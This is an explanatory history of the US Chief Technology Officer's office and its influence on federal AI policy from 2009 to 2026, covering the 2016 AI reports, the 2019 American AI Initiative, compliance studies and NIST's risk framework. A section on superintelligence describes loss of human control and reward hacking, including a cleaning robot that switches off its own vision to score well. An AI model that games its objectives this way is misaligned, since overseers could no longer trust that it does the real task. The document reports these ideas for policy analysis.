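# The Influence of the US Chief Technology Officer's Office on AI Policy

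## What the office is and how its influence can be judged

The United States Chief Technology Officer (US CTO) is a White House adviser on technology policy. Barack Obama promised the post during his 2008 presidential campaign and created it in 2009, and five people have held it since. The CTO's office consists of the CTO and the deputies and advisers who work under the title, and it has kept working through long periods when the top post was vacant. Its staff led or helped write several of the first US government documents on artificial intelligence (AI), including a 2016 report on the future of AI, a 2019 national strategy and 2020 guidance on regulation.

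The CTO works inside the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress set up in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology. OSTP manages the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a cabinet-level body set up in 1993 to coordinate science and technology policy across federal agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), also in the White House, prepares the president's budget and instructs agencies through memoranda. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidance that are voluntary for companies.

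### Legal basis and powers

The post had no basis in statute for its first eight years, until Obama signed the American Innovation and Competitiveness Act on January 6, 2017. Under the provision now in force, the U.S. Code's *Director; Associate Directors* section, the president may appoint up to four associate directors of OSTP, with the Senate's consent, and "is authorized to designate" one of them as CTO. The section requires OSTP to have a director but not a CTO, so a president can legally leave the post empty for a whole term. The Sunlight Foundation, which campaigned for open government, welcomed the change in *Congress makes the role of U.S. chief technology officer permanent* (2017), but "permanent" is too strong a word for what the law provides.

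The requirement for Senate confirmation comes from the associate directorship. Aneesh Chopra, the first CTO, was confirmed in 2009 because he also held a Senate-confirmed job in OSTP. The next two CTOs did not need confirmation, but every CTO since 2017 has needed it. Deputies need neither a presidential nomination nor a Senate vote, so an administration can run the office entirely through them. Doing so may reduce the office's influence. In a Congressional Research Service report, *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, Blevins and Roan (2023) observed that Senate-confirmed officials sometimes carry more weight in arguments between agencies.

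The 2017 law also placed the OSTP director between the CTO and the president. Obama's CTOs had held the rank of assistant to the president, according to the Obama White House's *Office of the Chief Technology Officer* page. The Sunlight Foundation urged the incoming president, Donald Trump, to restore that higher rank so that technical advice would arrive early in a decision.

The CTO has very few powers. Associate directors do whatever the OSTP director assigns them, and the director's main function, by statute, is to give advice. The director also helps OMB review research budgets and helps the president lead federal research programs. These provisions don't let the CTO issue a regulation, penalize a company or overrule an agency. OSTP does sometimes word its messages to agencies as instructions. In August 2022, for example, it told them to make the results of federally funded research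 free to read by the end of 2025. But agencies use their own legal powers to comply, and a reluctant agency has more to fear from the president or OMB than from OSTP. The NSTC may also have too little authority over the agencies it coordinates, a view that the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2019) attributed to some experts.

The office can still draft orders, convene interagency groups and give advice, all of which matter. The person who writes the first draft of an order chooses which options the president sees, and the person who chairs an interagency group decides what it discusses. Both kinds of influence depend on someone more powerful wanting the work.

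They also depend on staff, and OSTP has few of its own. Nextgov's *This is What The White House Science And Tech Office Has Been Up To* (2018) reported that OSTP had about 50 people in March 2018, compared with more than 130 at the end of Obama's presidency. By February 2020, according to figures Blevins and Roan obtained from OSTP, it had 71, of whom 43 were fellows or people on loan from agencies and outside institutions. Temporary staff bring current expertise, but they take their knowledge of unfinished work with them when they leave. For most of its early years, the small unit inside OSTP that coordinates federal AI programs had the equivalent of three full-time employees, all on loan.

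### The holders and the vacancies

| Years | Head of the office | Title | Senate confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2012 | Aneesh Chopra | US CTO | August 2009 |
| 2012–2014 | Todd Park | US CTO | None needed |
| 2014–2017 | Megan Smith | US CTO | None needed |
| 2017–2019 | Michael Kratsios | Deputy US CTO | None needed |
| 2019–2021 | Michael Kratsios | US CTO | August 2019 |
| 2021–2025 | Alexander Macgillivray, then Deirdre Mulligan | Principal deputy US CTO | None needed |
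| From January 2026 | Ethan Klein | US CTO | December 2025 |

Each CTO defined the job somewhat differently. Under Chopra, the federal chief information officer, who sits in OMB, took responsibility for technology inside the government and the CTO for technology outside it, a division that lasted. Chopra worked mainly on health technology, standards and open data. Park recruited engineers into government and helped rescue HealthCare.gov, the insurance website that failed at its launch in 2013. Smith, who came from Google, added data science. Kratsios, a former chief of staff at the investor Peter Thiel's firm, said in WorkScoop's *What, exactly, is a U.S. CTO?* that the office under Trump had taken a "very different track". It wrote national strategies for particular technologies, including AI and quantum computing, and left much of the modernization of government computing to a separate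 White House office under Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law and adviser.

Joe Biden never nominated a CTO. The team kept the CTO's name and continued as one of OSTP's six policy groups, led by a principal deputy. Members of Congress complained in 2022 that the vacancy was hurting radio spectrum policy. In May 2023 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a panel that Congress had created to advise the president, recommended that Biden fill the post immediately to support consistent AI policy across the executive branch.

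In March 2025, Trump nominated Klein, a nuclear engineer who had advised OSTP on AI during the first Trump term. The Senate took nine months to confirm him. FedScoop's *Trump's chief technology officer Ethan Klein confirmed by Senate* reports a 53 to 43 vote, with only Republicans in favor. Senators were voting on a batch of nominees together, so the count doesn't reliably show what they thought of Klein or the post.

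### Why credit is hard to assign

The office issued none of its three best-known AI documents in its own name, and the evidence for its role in them varies considerably.

The evidence of the office's influence is strongest for the October 2016 report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. It is an NSTC document, but its front matter lists Ed Felten, then deputy US CTO, as one of the two chairs of the subcommittee that developed it. The other chair came from NIST. The list shows who led the work, but not who wrote a given sentence or insisted on a given recommendation, since the subcommittee drew its members from many agencies.

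President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which launched the American AI Initiative, in February 2019, when the CTO post was vacant and Kratsios was the deputy. An executive order is formally the president's act and does not name its drafters, so the case for the office's leading role rests on accounts such as a WorkScoop profile, which describes the initiative as one of the flagship projects of Kratsios's office. The profile draws on an interview with Kratsios, who had good reason to agree with that description. It is good evidence that the office ran the project, but weaker evidence that the ideas began there.

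The evidence of the CTO's influence is weakest for M-21-06, the November 2020 memorandum on regulating AI. OMB issued it, signed by its director, Russell Vought. The 2019 order had required OMB to write such a memorandum in coordination with OSTP's director and the president's domestic and economic policy chiefs. OSTP's director at the time was Kelvin Droegemeier, but Kratsios, the CTO, presented the draft to the public in January 2020. OSTP's involvement is therefore documented, but the role of the CTO's team is inferred from Kratsios's public role.

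The same difficulty already affects newer work. In January 2025 Trump ordered an AI Action Plan. The order, as reprinted in the U.S. Code, assigned the job jointly to the president's science adviser, a special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, and the national security adviser. Klein (2025), in *Statement of Dr. Ethan A. Klein*, told the Senate that OSTP had authored the plan. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, credited Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, with a central role. These accounts are compatible, since a document of that size has many authors, but a reader's idea of who makes AI policy would depend on which account they read.

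### Three tests of influence

Writing a document is only the first step in influencing policy. An anonymous memorandum that changed how a regulator behaved would matter more than a well-documented report that nobody used. Three tests help distinguish such cases.

One test of the office's influence is whether later documents kept its wording or ideas. This is the easiest test to check, because the texts are public, and also the easiest to pass. A phrase can outlast the policy behind it, and two documents can resemble each other because both borrowed from a third. Comparing wording alone can also miss influence, because a new administration may keep its predecessor's policy under a new name.

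Another test of influence is whether agencies carried out the actions that a document ordered. Deadlines and named deliverables make this checkable, and agencies fail often enough that it is worth checking. For instance, Congress told OSTP to publish guidelines by February 9, 2023, on foreign programs that recruit US researchers. Blevins and Roan found that OSTP had not done so by July of that year. If an agency can miss a deadline set in law, it can certainly miss one set in an executive order. An agency can also meet its deadline with a plan that changes nothing.

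The most demanding test is whether the office changed anyone's behavior. A regulator might drop a planned rule, a company might test a system it would otherwise have released untested, or a foreign government might write a principle into its own law. Evidence of this influence is scarce because people seldom record why they acted. Even when they do, they may cite a government document to justify a decision they had already made.

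All three raise the question of what would have happened anyway. Canada, China and France had published national AI strategies before February 2019, so the United States would probably have produced one even without Kratsios. In such a case, it is more useful to ask whether the office brought the strategy forward or added something that other drafters would have left out.

Comparing the years with a CTO to the years without one is a poor way to judge the office's influence. The 2019 order was issued during a vacancy, and during the next vacancy a principal deputy ran the same team. The comparison does suggest that the title matters less than having capable people in the office and a president, or someone close to the president, who wants their work. The best evidence for the office's own influence would be a distinctive choice in one of its documents that later users adopted and traced back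 to it.

### Who held authority over AI in 2025 and 2026

The CTO's office has a strong formal position in the second Trump administration. Kratsios, a former CTO, returned as director of OSTP and science adviser to the president, and Klein, the current CTO, works under him.

Other officials, however, were closer to the decisions. From the start of the term David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, was special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, a role the press shortened to "AI czar". The January 2025 order that re-established the president's council of outside science advisers reflects the difference in rank (Federal Register, 2025). It gave Sacks's position an automatic seat on the council, while the CTO would get one only if the science adviser was also OSTP director and chose to grant it.

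Sacks left the czar's role in 2026 and became co-chair of that council, and Krishnan announced plans to leave at the end of June. By then, influence over AI policy had shifted mainly to the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*, published by The Information after Wiles had left that job, describes Wiles as the White House's undisputed "AI wrangler" for the preceding eight months, managing the departments and agencies with a part in AI policy. Wiles held no science or technology post. The influence came from closeness to Trump and control over what reached the president's desk, neither of which the 2017 law gave the CTO.

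In October Trump named the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as AI czar and head of a new coordinating group, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group had no statutory authority or budget and answered to Trump and Wiles. The other three leaders came from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) mentions neither Kratsios nor Klein.

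Wiles's period in charge ended soon after. By November 20, Stephen Miller was chief of staff (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*), and within days Clayton was also acting national cyber director. A former official of the federal cybersecurity agency told Sabin (2026, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*) that the change could give Clayton more influence over federal cybersecurity decisions. A senior administration official said Clayton meant to stay only until the Senate confirmed a successor.

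Klein's own role is unclear. The official biography on the Technology Modernization Fund's *Ethan Klein* page puts AI first among the technologies the CTO oversees, but lists no AI measure that Klein has led since taking office. The clearest guide to Klein's intentions is still a September 2025 statement to the Senate, made before confirmation. In it, Klein promised to continue carrying out the AI Action Plan and to remove "unnecessary barriers to innovation", and complained that debate over governing new technologies had at times "leaned too far toward restraint".

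## The 2016 reports and what they said about advanced AI

The CTO's office first shaped AI policy in 2016, when it led a White House study of what AI would mean for the country. The main result was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published that October with 23 recommendations. A plan for federally funded AI research came out alongside it, and a report on jobs followed in December.

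### How officials made the reports

OSTP set up an interagency subcommittee on AI in May 2016. Felten, a Princeton professor serving in the CTO's office, co-chaired it with Michael Garris of NIST, and Terah Lyons, an adviser to the CTO, was its executive secretary. More than 2,000 people attended the five public workshops that OSTP held with universities and other partners between May and July. The workshops covered law, social benefits, emerging topics, safety and control, and the economy. OSTP also asked for written comments and received 161, most of which advised against broad regulation of AI at that stage. Megan Smith, the CTO, signed the cover letter with OSTP's director, John Holdren.

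The office can claim less credit for the research plan. Peter Stone, a computer scientist in Texas who described both efforts for Revista Idees in 2019, credited Felten with leading the workshops. But a separate task force wrote the plan, and one of its chairs was Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation. The plan set out seven strategies, from long-term research investment to workforce studies. The fourth was to make AI systems safe and secure.

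The Executive Office of the President's jobs report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), was also a joint product, produced by a team from five White House offices and signed by five people, including Smith. It cited estimates that automation threatened between 9 and 47 percent of jobs over the next decade or two. It recommended investing in AI, training people for new kinds of work and strengthening support for workers who lost their jobs. The October report had called for this study by the end of the year, and the team delivered it on December 20, a month before Obama left office. The next Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, told a reporter that the issue was "not even on my radar screen". He thought large effects on jobs were 50 to 100 years away.

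### The argument on superintelligence

The October report distinguished narrow AI, which does one kind of task, from general AI, which would match people across the full range of cognitive tasks. It also discussed superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. Some researchers expected that a sufficiently capable AI could design a better one, which could design a better one still, until AI reached that level. In the worst version of this scenario, people would lose control of their future or die out.

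The council concluded that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It said general AI was at least decades away, because decades of attempts to build it out of narrow systems had made little headway. It also argued that in the near to medium term, the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the concerns were justified. It should tackle the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and fund research on longer-term ones.

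In their letter, Smith and Holdren called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years, or by October 2036. Half of that time has passed, and although the forecast could still turn out to be right, "very unlikely" is no longer a reasonable description of the odds. By late 2026, a single AI model can write software, translate languages and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. AI agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

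OSTP had asked researchers what signs would suggest that general AI was getting close, and the report included their answers. One sign was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned from one task to others. The report's example was a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry. Another sign was a single method that did the work of several. Large language models had shown both signs by the early 2020s. Progress has been slower on a third, a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does.

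The council's view was common in 2016, but the report's own evidence did not justify so much confidence. It cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with "very unlikely" by 2036. According to a footnote, technology forecasts more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than a coin flip. When the jobs report repeated the forecast two months later, it changed "very unlikely" to "unlikely" without explanation.

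The claim about policy was more defensible. In 2016 no AI system was close to escaping human control, and hiring technical experts, testing systems and paying for safety research made sense on any view of the future. But the claim holds only while very capable AI is far off. A government worried about bias, fraud and accidents can regulate AI product by product, while one worried about losing control has reason to inspect the most capable models before release, or even to slow their development, which would do great harm if the fear were mistaken. The two concerns now lead to different policies in practice. In June 2026, for example, Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

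There was also a case for acting early even if the danger was distant, because institutions take years to build. Elon Musk made this case at a meeting of state governors in 2017, saying that by the time governments reacted to AI, "it's too late". PBS's *Can Government Keep Up with Artificial Intelligence?* (2017) contains a possible reply from Felten, who warned against tailoring policy too closely to current technology and preferred standards for how well a system must perform. Detailed rules written in 2016 would probably have been aimed at the wrong systems. That is a good argument against writing rules early, though it gives little reason to delay preparation.

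The conclusion that superintelligence should have little effect on policy was therefore reasonable advice for 2016, but it came with no date for reconsidering it, so someone needed to keep checking whether the forecast still held.

The council's report addressed AI safety, quoting at length from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper published that summer whose first author, Dario Amodei, had spoken at the safety workshop in Pittsburgh. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision, a failure called reward hacking. The robot also has to follow people's wishes when they can't constantly check its work, such as by throwing away sweet wrappers but keeping stray phones. Scalable oversight is the problem of training a system well when human checks are scarce.

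The report introduced federal officials to both problems, which later became central to research on controlling advanced AI. Its weakness was that it discussed them separately from superintelligence. It treated reward hacking as a practical engineering problem and loss of control as speculation, although one of the main ways people could lose control is through a very capable system that games its objectives.

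Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, approved of the council's position, writing that the report "wisely ignores" worries about machines supplanting humanity. Bundy (2017), in *Review of “Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence”*, called the successful systems of the day idiot savants and saw no sign that progress toward general AI would improve in the foreseeable future. He criticized the report's treatment of nearer problems, saying that it didn't explain how to get usable explanations out of machine learning, didn't address companies' mass collection of personal data, and left the hard questions about jobs and weapons to later work. The review shows that the council's position was respectable among specialists, but not that it was correct, since Bundy relied on the same forecast as the council.

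### What became of the recommendations

Recommendations 10 and 12 were safeguards in case the report's forecast was wrong. In Recommendation 10, the council told the subcommittee to track milestones in AI and report on them regularly to senior officials. In Recommendation 12, it asked companies to keep the government informed of their progress, including milestones they expected to reach soon. The council recognized that progress would become harder to follow if competition made the laboratories more secretive.

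Seven years later, President Biden made some of this reporting compulsory. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies training the most powerful models to report their training plans, their protection against theft and the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents power over industry. For most models, the requirement applied if training used more than 10^26 computing operations.

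The order clearly resembles recommendation 12, but there is little evidence that the recommendation was its source. The order cites other White House and NIST documents but not the 2016 report. A much closer precedent was the set of voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made at the White House in July 2023, which included sharing information about risks. The order also covered particular models, whereas the 2016 council wanted to know how close the whole field was to general AI.

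The reporting duties ended when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized a proposed rule on regular reporting. In a December 2025 order, the White House described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

Recommendation 16 asked federal agencies to take extra care that AI systems used in important decisions about individuals were effective and fair, and to judge this by testing. OSTP returned to both concerns in October 2022 in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding set of five principles that includes safe and effective systems and protection from algorithmic discrimination.

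Biden's 2023 order required OMB to set safeguards derived partly from the Blueprint. OMB did so in March 2024 in memorandum M-24-10, which required agencies to test AI that affected people's rights or safety, assess its effects, and stop using systems that fell short unless they obtained a waiver or extension. In January 2025 Trump ordered a revision, and that April OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-21. The new version kept testing and impact assessments for "high-impact" AI but dropped the specific duties on algorithmic discrimination. The part of recommendation 16 about whether systems work has therefore lasted better than the part about fairness.

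It is unclear whether the 2016 report influenced the Blueprint. OSTP published both documents, but a different team wrote the Blueprint after its own consultation in 2021 and 2022. Both may also draw on a 2014 White House study of big data, since the 2016 report describes its concerns about fairness as "the same concerns voiced previously" in that study. The similarity could have come from that earlier work or from the wider debate about biased software, rather than from recommendation 16 of the 2016 report.

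Recommendation 19 asked AI specialists, safety engineers and their professional societies, rather than the government, to build a mature field of AI safety engineering, as earlier generations had done for aircraft and power plants. The report mentioned the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. By 2024, AI companies and government researchers were sketching safety cases for advanced models, though they could have taken the idea directly from the nuclear and aviation industries, where it was already standard. The government eventually took on some of the work that recommendation 19 had left to the professions, through NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the Commerce Department's testing center, founded as the US AI Safety Institute and later renamed CAISI.

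### The research plans and the lost years

Later administrations built on the research plan more clearly than on the other two documents. The Trump administration updated it in June 2019, keeping all seven strategies and adding an eighth on partnerships between government and industry. The Biden administration updated it again in May 2023, keeping those eight and adding a ninth on international collaboration.

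Both revisions of the 2016 plan kept its safety strategy, including its most unusual passage, a section on long-term safety and value alignment. The section considered AI systems that might one day rewrite their own software. It called for research on systems that check whether they are still pursuing their designers' goals, on ways to confine a system during testing, and on methods by which AI could learn what people value. The accompanying report played down superintelligence, but the two documents were consistent because the council had favored research on long-term risks.

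The 2019 update reprinted the passage, but its new material focused on making systems robust, trustworthy and resistant to attack. The 2023 plan more bluntly listed existential risk from general AI among the long-term dangers. The second Trump administration has been preparing a successor since April 2025, when it asked for public comments. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 said the new plan should prioritize understanding how AI systems work internally, controlling them and making them reliable. Those aims overlap with the 2016 strategy, but the overlap doesn't show that anyone was working from it.

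Each update names its predecessor and builds on its text, which is evidence that the later plans descend from the earlier ones. Al Naqvi, who wrote a book about American AI strategy, argued that the 2019 plan was "essentially the 2016 plan", with seven of its eight strategies carried over. In a chapter of that book, *The Great Deception of the 2016 RFI*, he also accused OSTP of hiding the Obama administration's work so that Trump could claim a series of firsts. His criticism is only half convincing, because the 2019 plan names the 2016 plan as its predecessor.

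Naqvi's count is correct, but the administration did not hide the continuity in the plan itself, which it titled a "2019 Update". The accusation fits OSTP's publicity better. The office's 2020 annual report said Trump had made history as the first president to name AI as an administration research priority. That may be true in a narrow sense, but it leaves out how much Obama's officials had already done.

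Naqvi's account that little changed seems to conflict with reporting from the time. In the summer of 2017, PBS found that the posts of OSTP director and CTO were both vacant. Most of the AI experts in the CTO's office and the national security division had left, and nobody had replaced them. OSTP declined to comment because its policy lead for AI was away for an extended period. OSTP had co-hosted a workshop in New York on AI's social effects in 2016, but no serving White House official attended the 2017 event. Ryan Calo, a law professor who had worked with OSTP on the 2016 workshops, thought the new administration was not hostile to AI but "not as planful".

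*After Some Activity in the Obama Years, Regulation of AI Has Quieted Down*, an undated National Press Foundation article, describes a similar lull in regulation. It adds only a little support because it summarizes one speaker's talk to journalists in a program IBM paid for. Stone's account is stronger. Stone, a researcher who followed federal policy closely, knew of few concrete steps to carry out the 2016 plan in the two years after its release. Stone saw real progress only in 2019, with the updated plan and then a call from the National Science Foundation and four other agencies for new AI research institutes, at up to $20 million each.

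Both accounts can be true, because the text of the plan survived while most of the people who could act on it left. Naqvi's count of strategies measures how much of the wording lasted, not whether anyone carried the strategies out. The subcommittee also survived, at least on paper, with its charter extended to January 2018. Any milestone reports it sent in response to recommendation 10 were not made public. Those years were important ones to report on, because in 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design on which nearly all later language models depend.

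### The "super intelligence" measures of 2026

Superintelligence had been a marginal topic in federal policy before September 29, 2026, when Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their letters, websites and policy documents. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the new term means whatever US law already defines as AI. Michael Kratsios, the former CTO who now runs OSTP, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and advise on whether it should replace the one in law.

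The 2016 report had used "super intelligence" for machines beyond people's ability to understand or control. Under the 2026 order, the term also covers narrow systems, such as a program that sorts mail. Bundy had argued in 2016 that the public could not sensibly discuss the dangers of AI without understanding the difference between narrow and general systems. Using one term for both makes that difference harder to express. Unlike in 2016, the only consultation the order cited was a poll on Trump's social network, in which 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes favored "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

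On the same day, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a safety pact at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

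Days later, Jay Clayton's new task force was given 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Xinhua's Chinese-language article *美国国家情报总监出任白宫AI事务主管* (2026) lists the vice president, the defense and treasury secretaries and Susie Wiles among its members. The task force is to review how companies and agencies report data leaks, hacking and other security incidents, and to recommend ways to improve the government's emergency response.

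None of this coverage traces the order, the pact or the task force to the 2016 reports. The pact's closest precedent is the set of promises companies made in 2023. The task force resembles the 2016 subcommittee in that both had to work out what AI meant for the whole government. But an intelligence chief leads the task force and its named members are mostly cabinet-level politicians, while a deputy CTO and a NIST scientist led the subcommittee. The one clear personal link is Amodei, who explained the cleaning robot's failures to officials in Pittsburgh in 2016 and signed the 2026 pact as head of Anthropic.

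## The 2019 American AI Initiative and the work it gave NIST

The 2016 reports made recommendations that agencies were free to ignore. The American AI Initiative had more force because Trump launched it with an executive order. He signed *Executive Order 13859* (2019) on February 11, while Kratsios was running the CTO's office as deputy. The order gave agencies tasks in research, data, standards, regulation and training, and the NSTC's Select Committee on AI coordinated the work.

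### What the order required

Agencies that fund or carry out AI research had to treat it as a priority, "as appropriate" to their missions, and budget a suitable amount for it. Each year, within 90 days of receiving their money from Congress, they had to tell OMB and OSTP which programs this covered and how much they expected to spend. OSTP would see where federal AI money was going, but each agency decided how much to spend.

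The order also tried to open government resources to outside researchers. Every agency had to review its data and models for material those researchers could use, and OMB had 90 days to ask the public which data and models it wanted. Six agencies, including the Energy Department and NASA, had to give AI projects priority on their high-performance computers where appropriate.

OMB had 180 days to write a memorandum on how agencies should approach regulating AI, and regulators had another 180 days to submit plans for following it. NIST had 180 days to plan the government's part in developing technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems". Agencies that fund education had to favor AI within their existing fellowship and service programs and give preference to American citizens. A separate plan, which officials could classify, would protect American AI from foreign rivals.

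The order provided no new money, which only Congress can do, and it made every task "subject to the availability of appropriations". Its deadlines were for notices, reports and plans, and it set no target for how much data agencies should release or how many people they should train. It also defined AI as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which doesn't help an official decide whether a particular program counts. Congress had put a more useful definition into a defense law the year before.

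Safety was a small part of the order. One of its five principles called for fewer barriers to "the safe testing and deployment of AI technologies", but the word "safety" appears only in passages about sharing federal data, models and computing. Public trust was more prominent. The United States had to "foster public trust and confidence in AI technologies" and protect civil liberties and privacy to "fully realize the potential" of AI. Trust was therefore partly a way to get people to use AI. The order didn't require any company to test a system, and it didn't mention loss of human control. However, the research plan that the administration updated four months later kept its section on long-term safety.

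### How much of it agencies carried out

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked whether agencies had done what they were supposed to do. The study first appeared in December 2022 as Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy*, published by the university's institute for human-centered AI. Besides the 2019 order, it covered two measures on the government's own use of AI:

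- Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 set nine principles for that use and told agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI systems.
- The AI in Government Act of 2020 required a center of AI expertise at the General Services Administration, OMB guidance on buying and using AI, and a federal job category for AI specialists.

The researchers divided the three texts into 45 requirements and looked for public evidence of each in October and November 2022. They also searched agency by agency for the inventories and the plans on regulating AI. For the inventories, they started with 278 federal agencies and removed the military, intelligence and independent regulatory bodies that the 2020 order exempted, which left 220. For the plans, they examined 41 agencies. They looked for each document at the web address where it should have been posted, searched the web and the agency's site, and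 checked the library at AI.gov.

They could verify that agencies had met fewer than 40 percent of the requirements. The 2023 version puts the figure at 27 percent. Its summary table appears to have two column headings swapped, because the totals contradict the text. With the headings corrected, the results are:

| Measure | Verified as done | Unclear | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 (2019) | 39% | 57% | 4% |
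| Executive Order 13960 (2020) | 13% | 75% | 13% |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| All 45 requirements | 27% | 58% | 16% |

The true share of completed requirements could be anywhere from 27 to 84 percent, because those in the "unclear" column may or may not have been completed. The researchers could see only public records, and an agency told to "consider" something could have done so without leaving one. The American AI Initiative did better than the other two measures, but several of its results came late. The Select Committee's report on cloud computing, for example, arrived about 16 months after the deadline.

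Agencies did worse at publishing regulatory plans, which identify their authority over AI. Only five of the 41 had published one. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 laws that let it regulate AI and four actions it intended to take, while the Energy Department wrote "None" in every section. Neither the Transportation Department, which oversees the safety of cars and aircraft, nor the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, published a plan.

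The 88 percent figure needs some caution. The researchers asked a member of the Select Committee which agencies had to file plans but got no answer, so they estimated the list of 41 themselves. The 2019 order also required agencies only to send their plans to OMB. OMB later required them to post the plans online, so an agency could have obeyed the order and still counted as a failure in the study.

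Of the 220 agencies, 76 percent had no AI inventory, but some of those may not have used AI. Among the 49 agencies and sub-agencies already known to use it, 47 percent had no inventory. The published inventories also had gaps. Customs and Border Protection left out its face-matching system for travelers, even though it had built a public website about the system.

Lawrence and colleagues blamed a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, made worse by vague instructions. Low priority was probably part of the problem too, since at least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation after the first version of the study came out, and they are unlikely to have hired many AI experts in the meantime.

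### Better compliance after 2023

Stanford HAI's later *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, which followed the 150 requirements of Biden's 2023 order, found that agencies had improved. The researchers could confirm 11 of the 21 actions that the White House said agencies had completed on time after 90 days, and 49 of 69 after 180 days. These rates aren't comparable with those from 2022, because they cover only work that the White House had already claimed was finished. But the White House was now publishing such claims, so outsiders could check them.

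A second study, Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), examined the compliance plans that OMB required in 2024. It found that 86 percent of large agencies had filed a plan or stated that they didn't use AI, compared with the 12 percent that had published plans under the 2019 order. The comparison exaggerates the change, since the earlier group included many small regulators. Only 55 of all 266 agencies in the new study had published a plan or such a statement. Still, the 24 main departments and agencies all posted plans within weeks of the deadline. OMB had also required agencies to appoint a chief AI officer, which at least made someone responsible, although 89 percent of the publicly named officers had another main job.

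The inventories have lasted longer than most of these measures. Congress wrote them into law in December 2022, and the Biden administration continued them. According to a Brookings Institution study summarized by Digital Government Hub (2026), 41 agencies were reporting more than 3,600 uses of AI by 2025. That is about five times as many as in 2023, though better reporting may account for some of the rise.

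Even a poorly enforced executive order may influence departments more than advice does. *Who Followed the Blueprint?* (Lage, Pruitt and Arnold, 2024) examined how 15 federal departments responded to OSTP's non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and found limited evidence that it had directly changed what they did. Much of the relevant work had started earlier or came from the need to comply with previous executive orders on trustworthy AI. The paper called for more rigorous research, but its finding suggests that the office had more effect when it could get a president to sign an order.

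### How NIST came to write the risk framework

The American AI Initiative's most lasting effect may have come through NIST. The agency already had a link to the CTO's office through Garris, who had co-chaired the 2016 subcommittee. Even without that link, NIST would have been an obvious choice for technical work on AI because it had been testing face recognition software for years.

The CTO's office probably contributed most at the next step, the 2019 order. If Kratsios's team led the drafting, as accounts from the time suggest, it gave NIST, which had general expertise, a specific White House assignment with a deadline. NIST supplied most of the content of the resulting standards plan, which it published that August, the month it was due. The plan recommended that federal agencies do more to set AI standards and support research on measuring whether systems are trustworthy.

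Congress, rather than the order, asked NIST for a guide to managing AI risks. The National AI Initiative Act, part of the defense bill for fiscal 2021, gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary risk management framework. The bill became law on January 1, 2021, over Trump's veto, which was unrelated to AI. Congress had a good model in NIST's 2014 cybersecurity framework, so it didn't need the CTO's office to suggest the idea.

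The office's influence is clearer elsewhere in the act. Congress kept the idea of a national AI initiative and created an office inside OSTP to coordinate it. The new office's first director, Lynne Parker, was then a deputy CTO and had helped lead the 2016 research plan. Congress might well have passed an AI law without the 2019 order, but the law would probably have looked somewhat different.

NIST then spent about 18 months on workshops, drafts and public comments, and published the AI Risk Management Framework on January 26, 2023, a few weeks late. The CTO post was vacant throughout this period. Most of the credit goes to Congress for the framework's existence and to NIST for its contents.

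### What the framework asks and who uses it

The framework divides the work of managing AI risks into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital, for example, might want software to decide which patients a doctor should see first. To govern the risks, its managers would decide who is responsible for the system and who can stop it. To map them, staff would describe what the software is for, where they will use it and whom its mistakes could hurt. They would then measure how well it works, including whether it does worse for some groups of patients. Finally, they would manage the risks by fixing the most serious ones, watching the system in use and withdrawing it if necessary.

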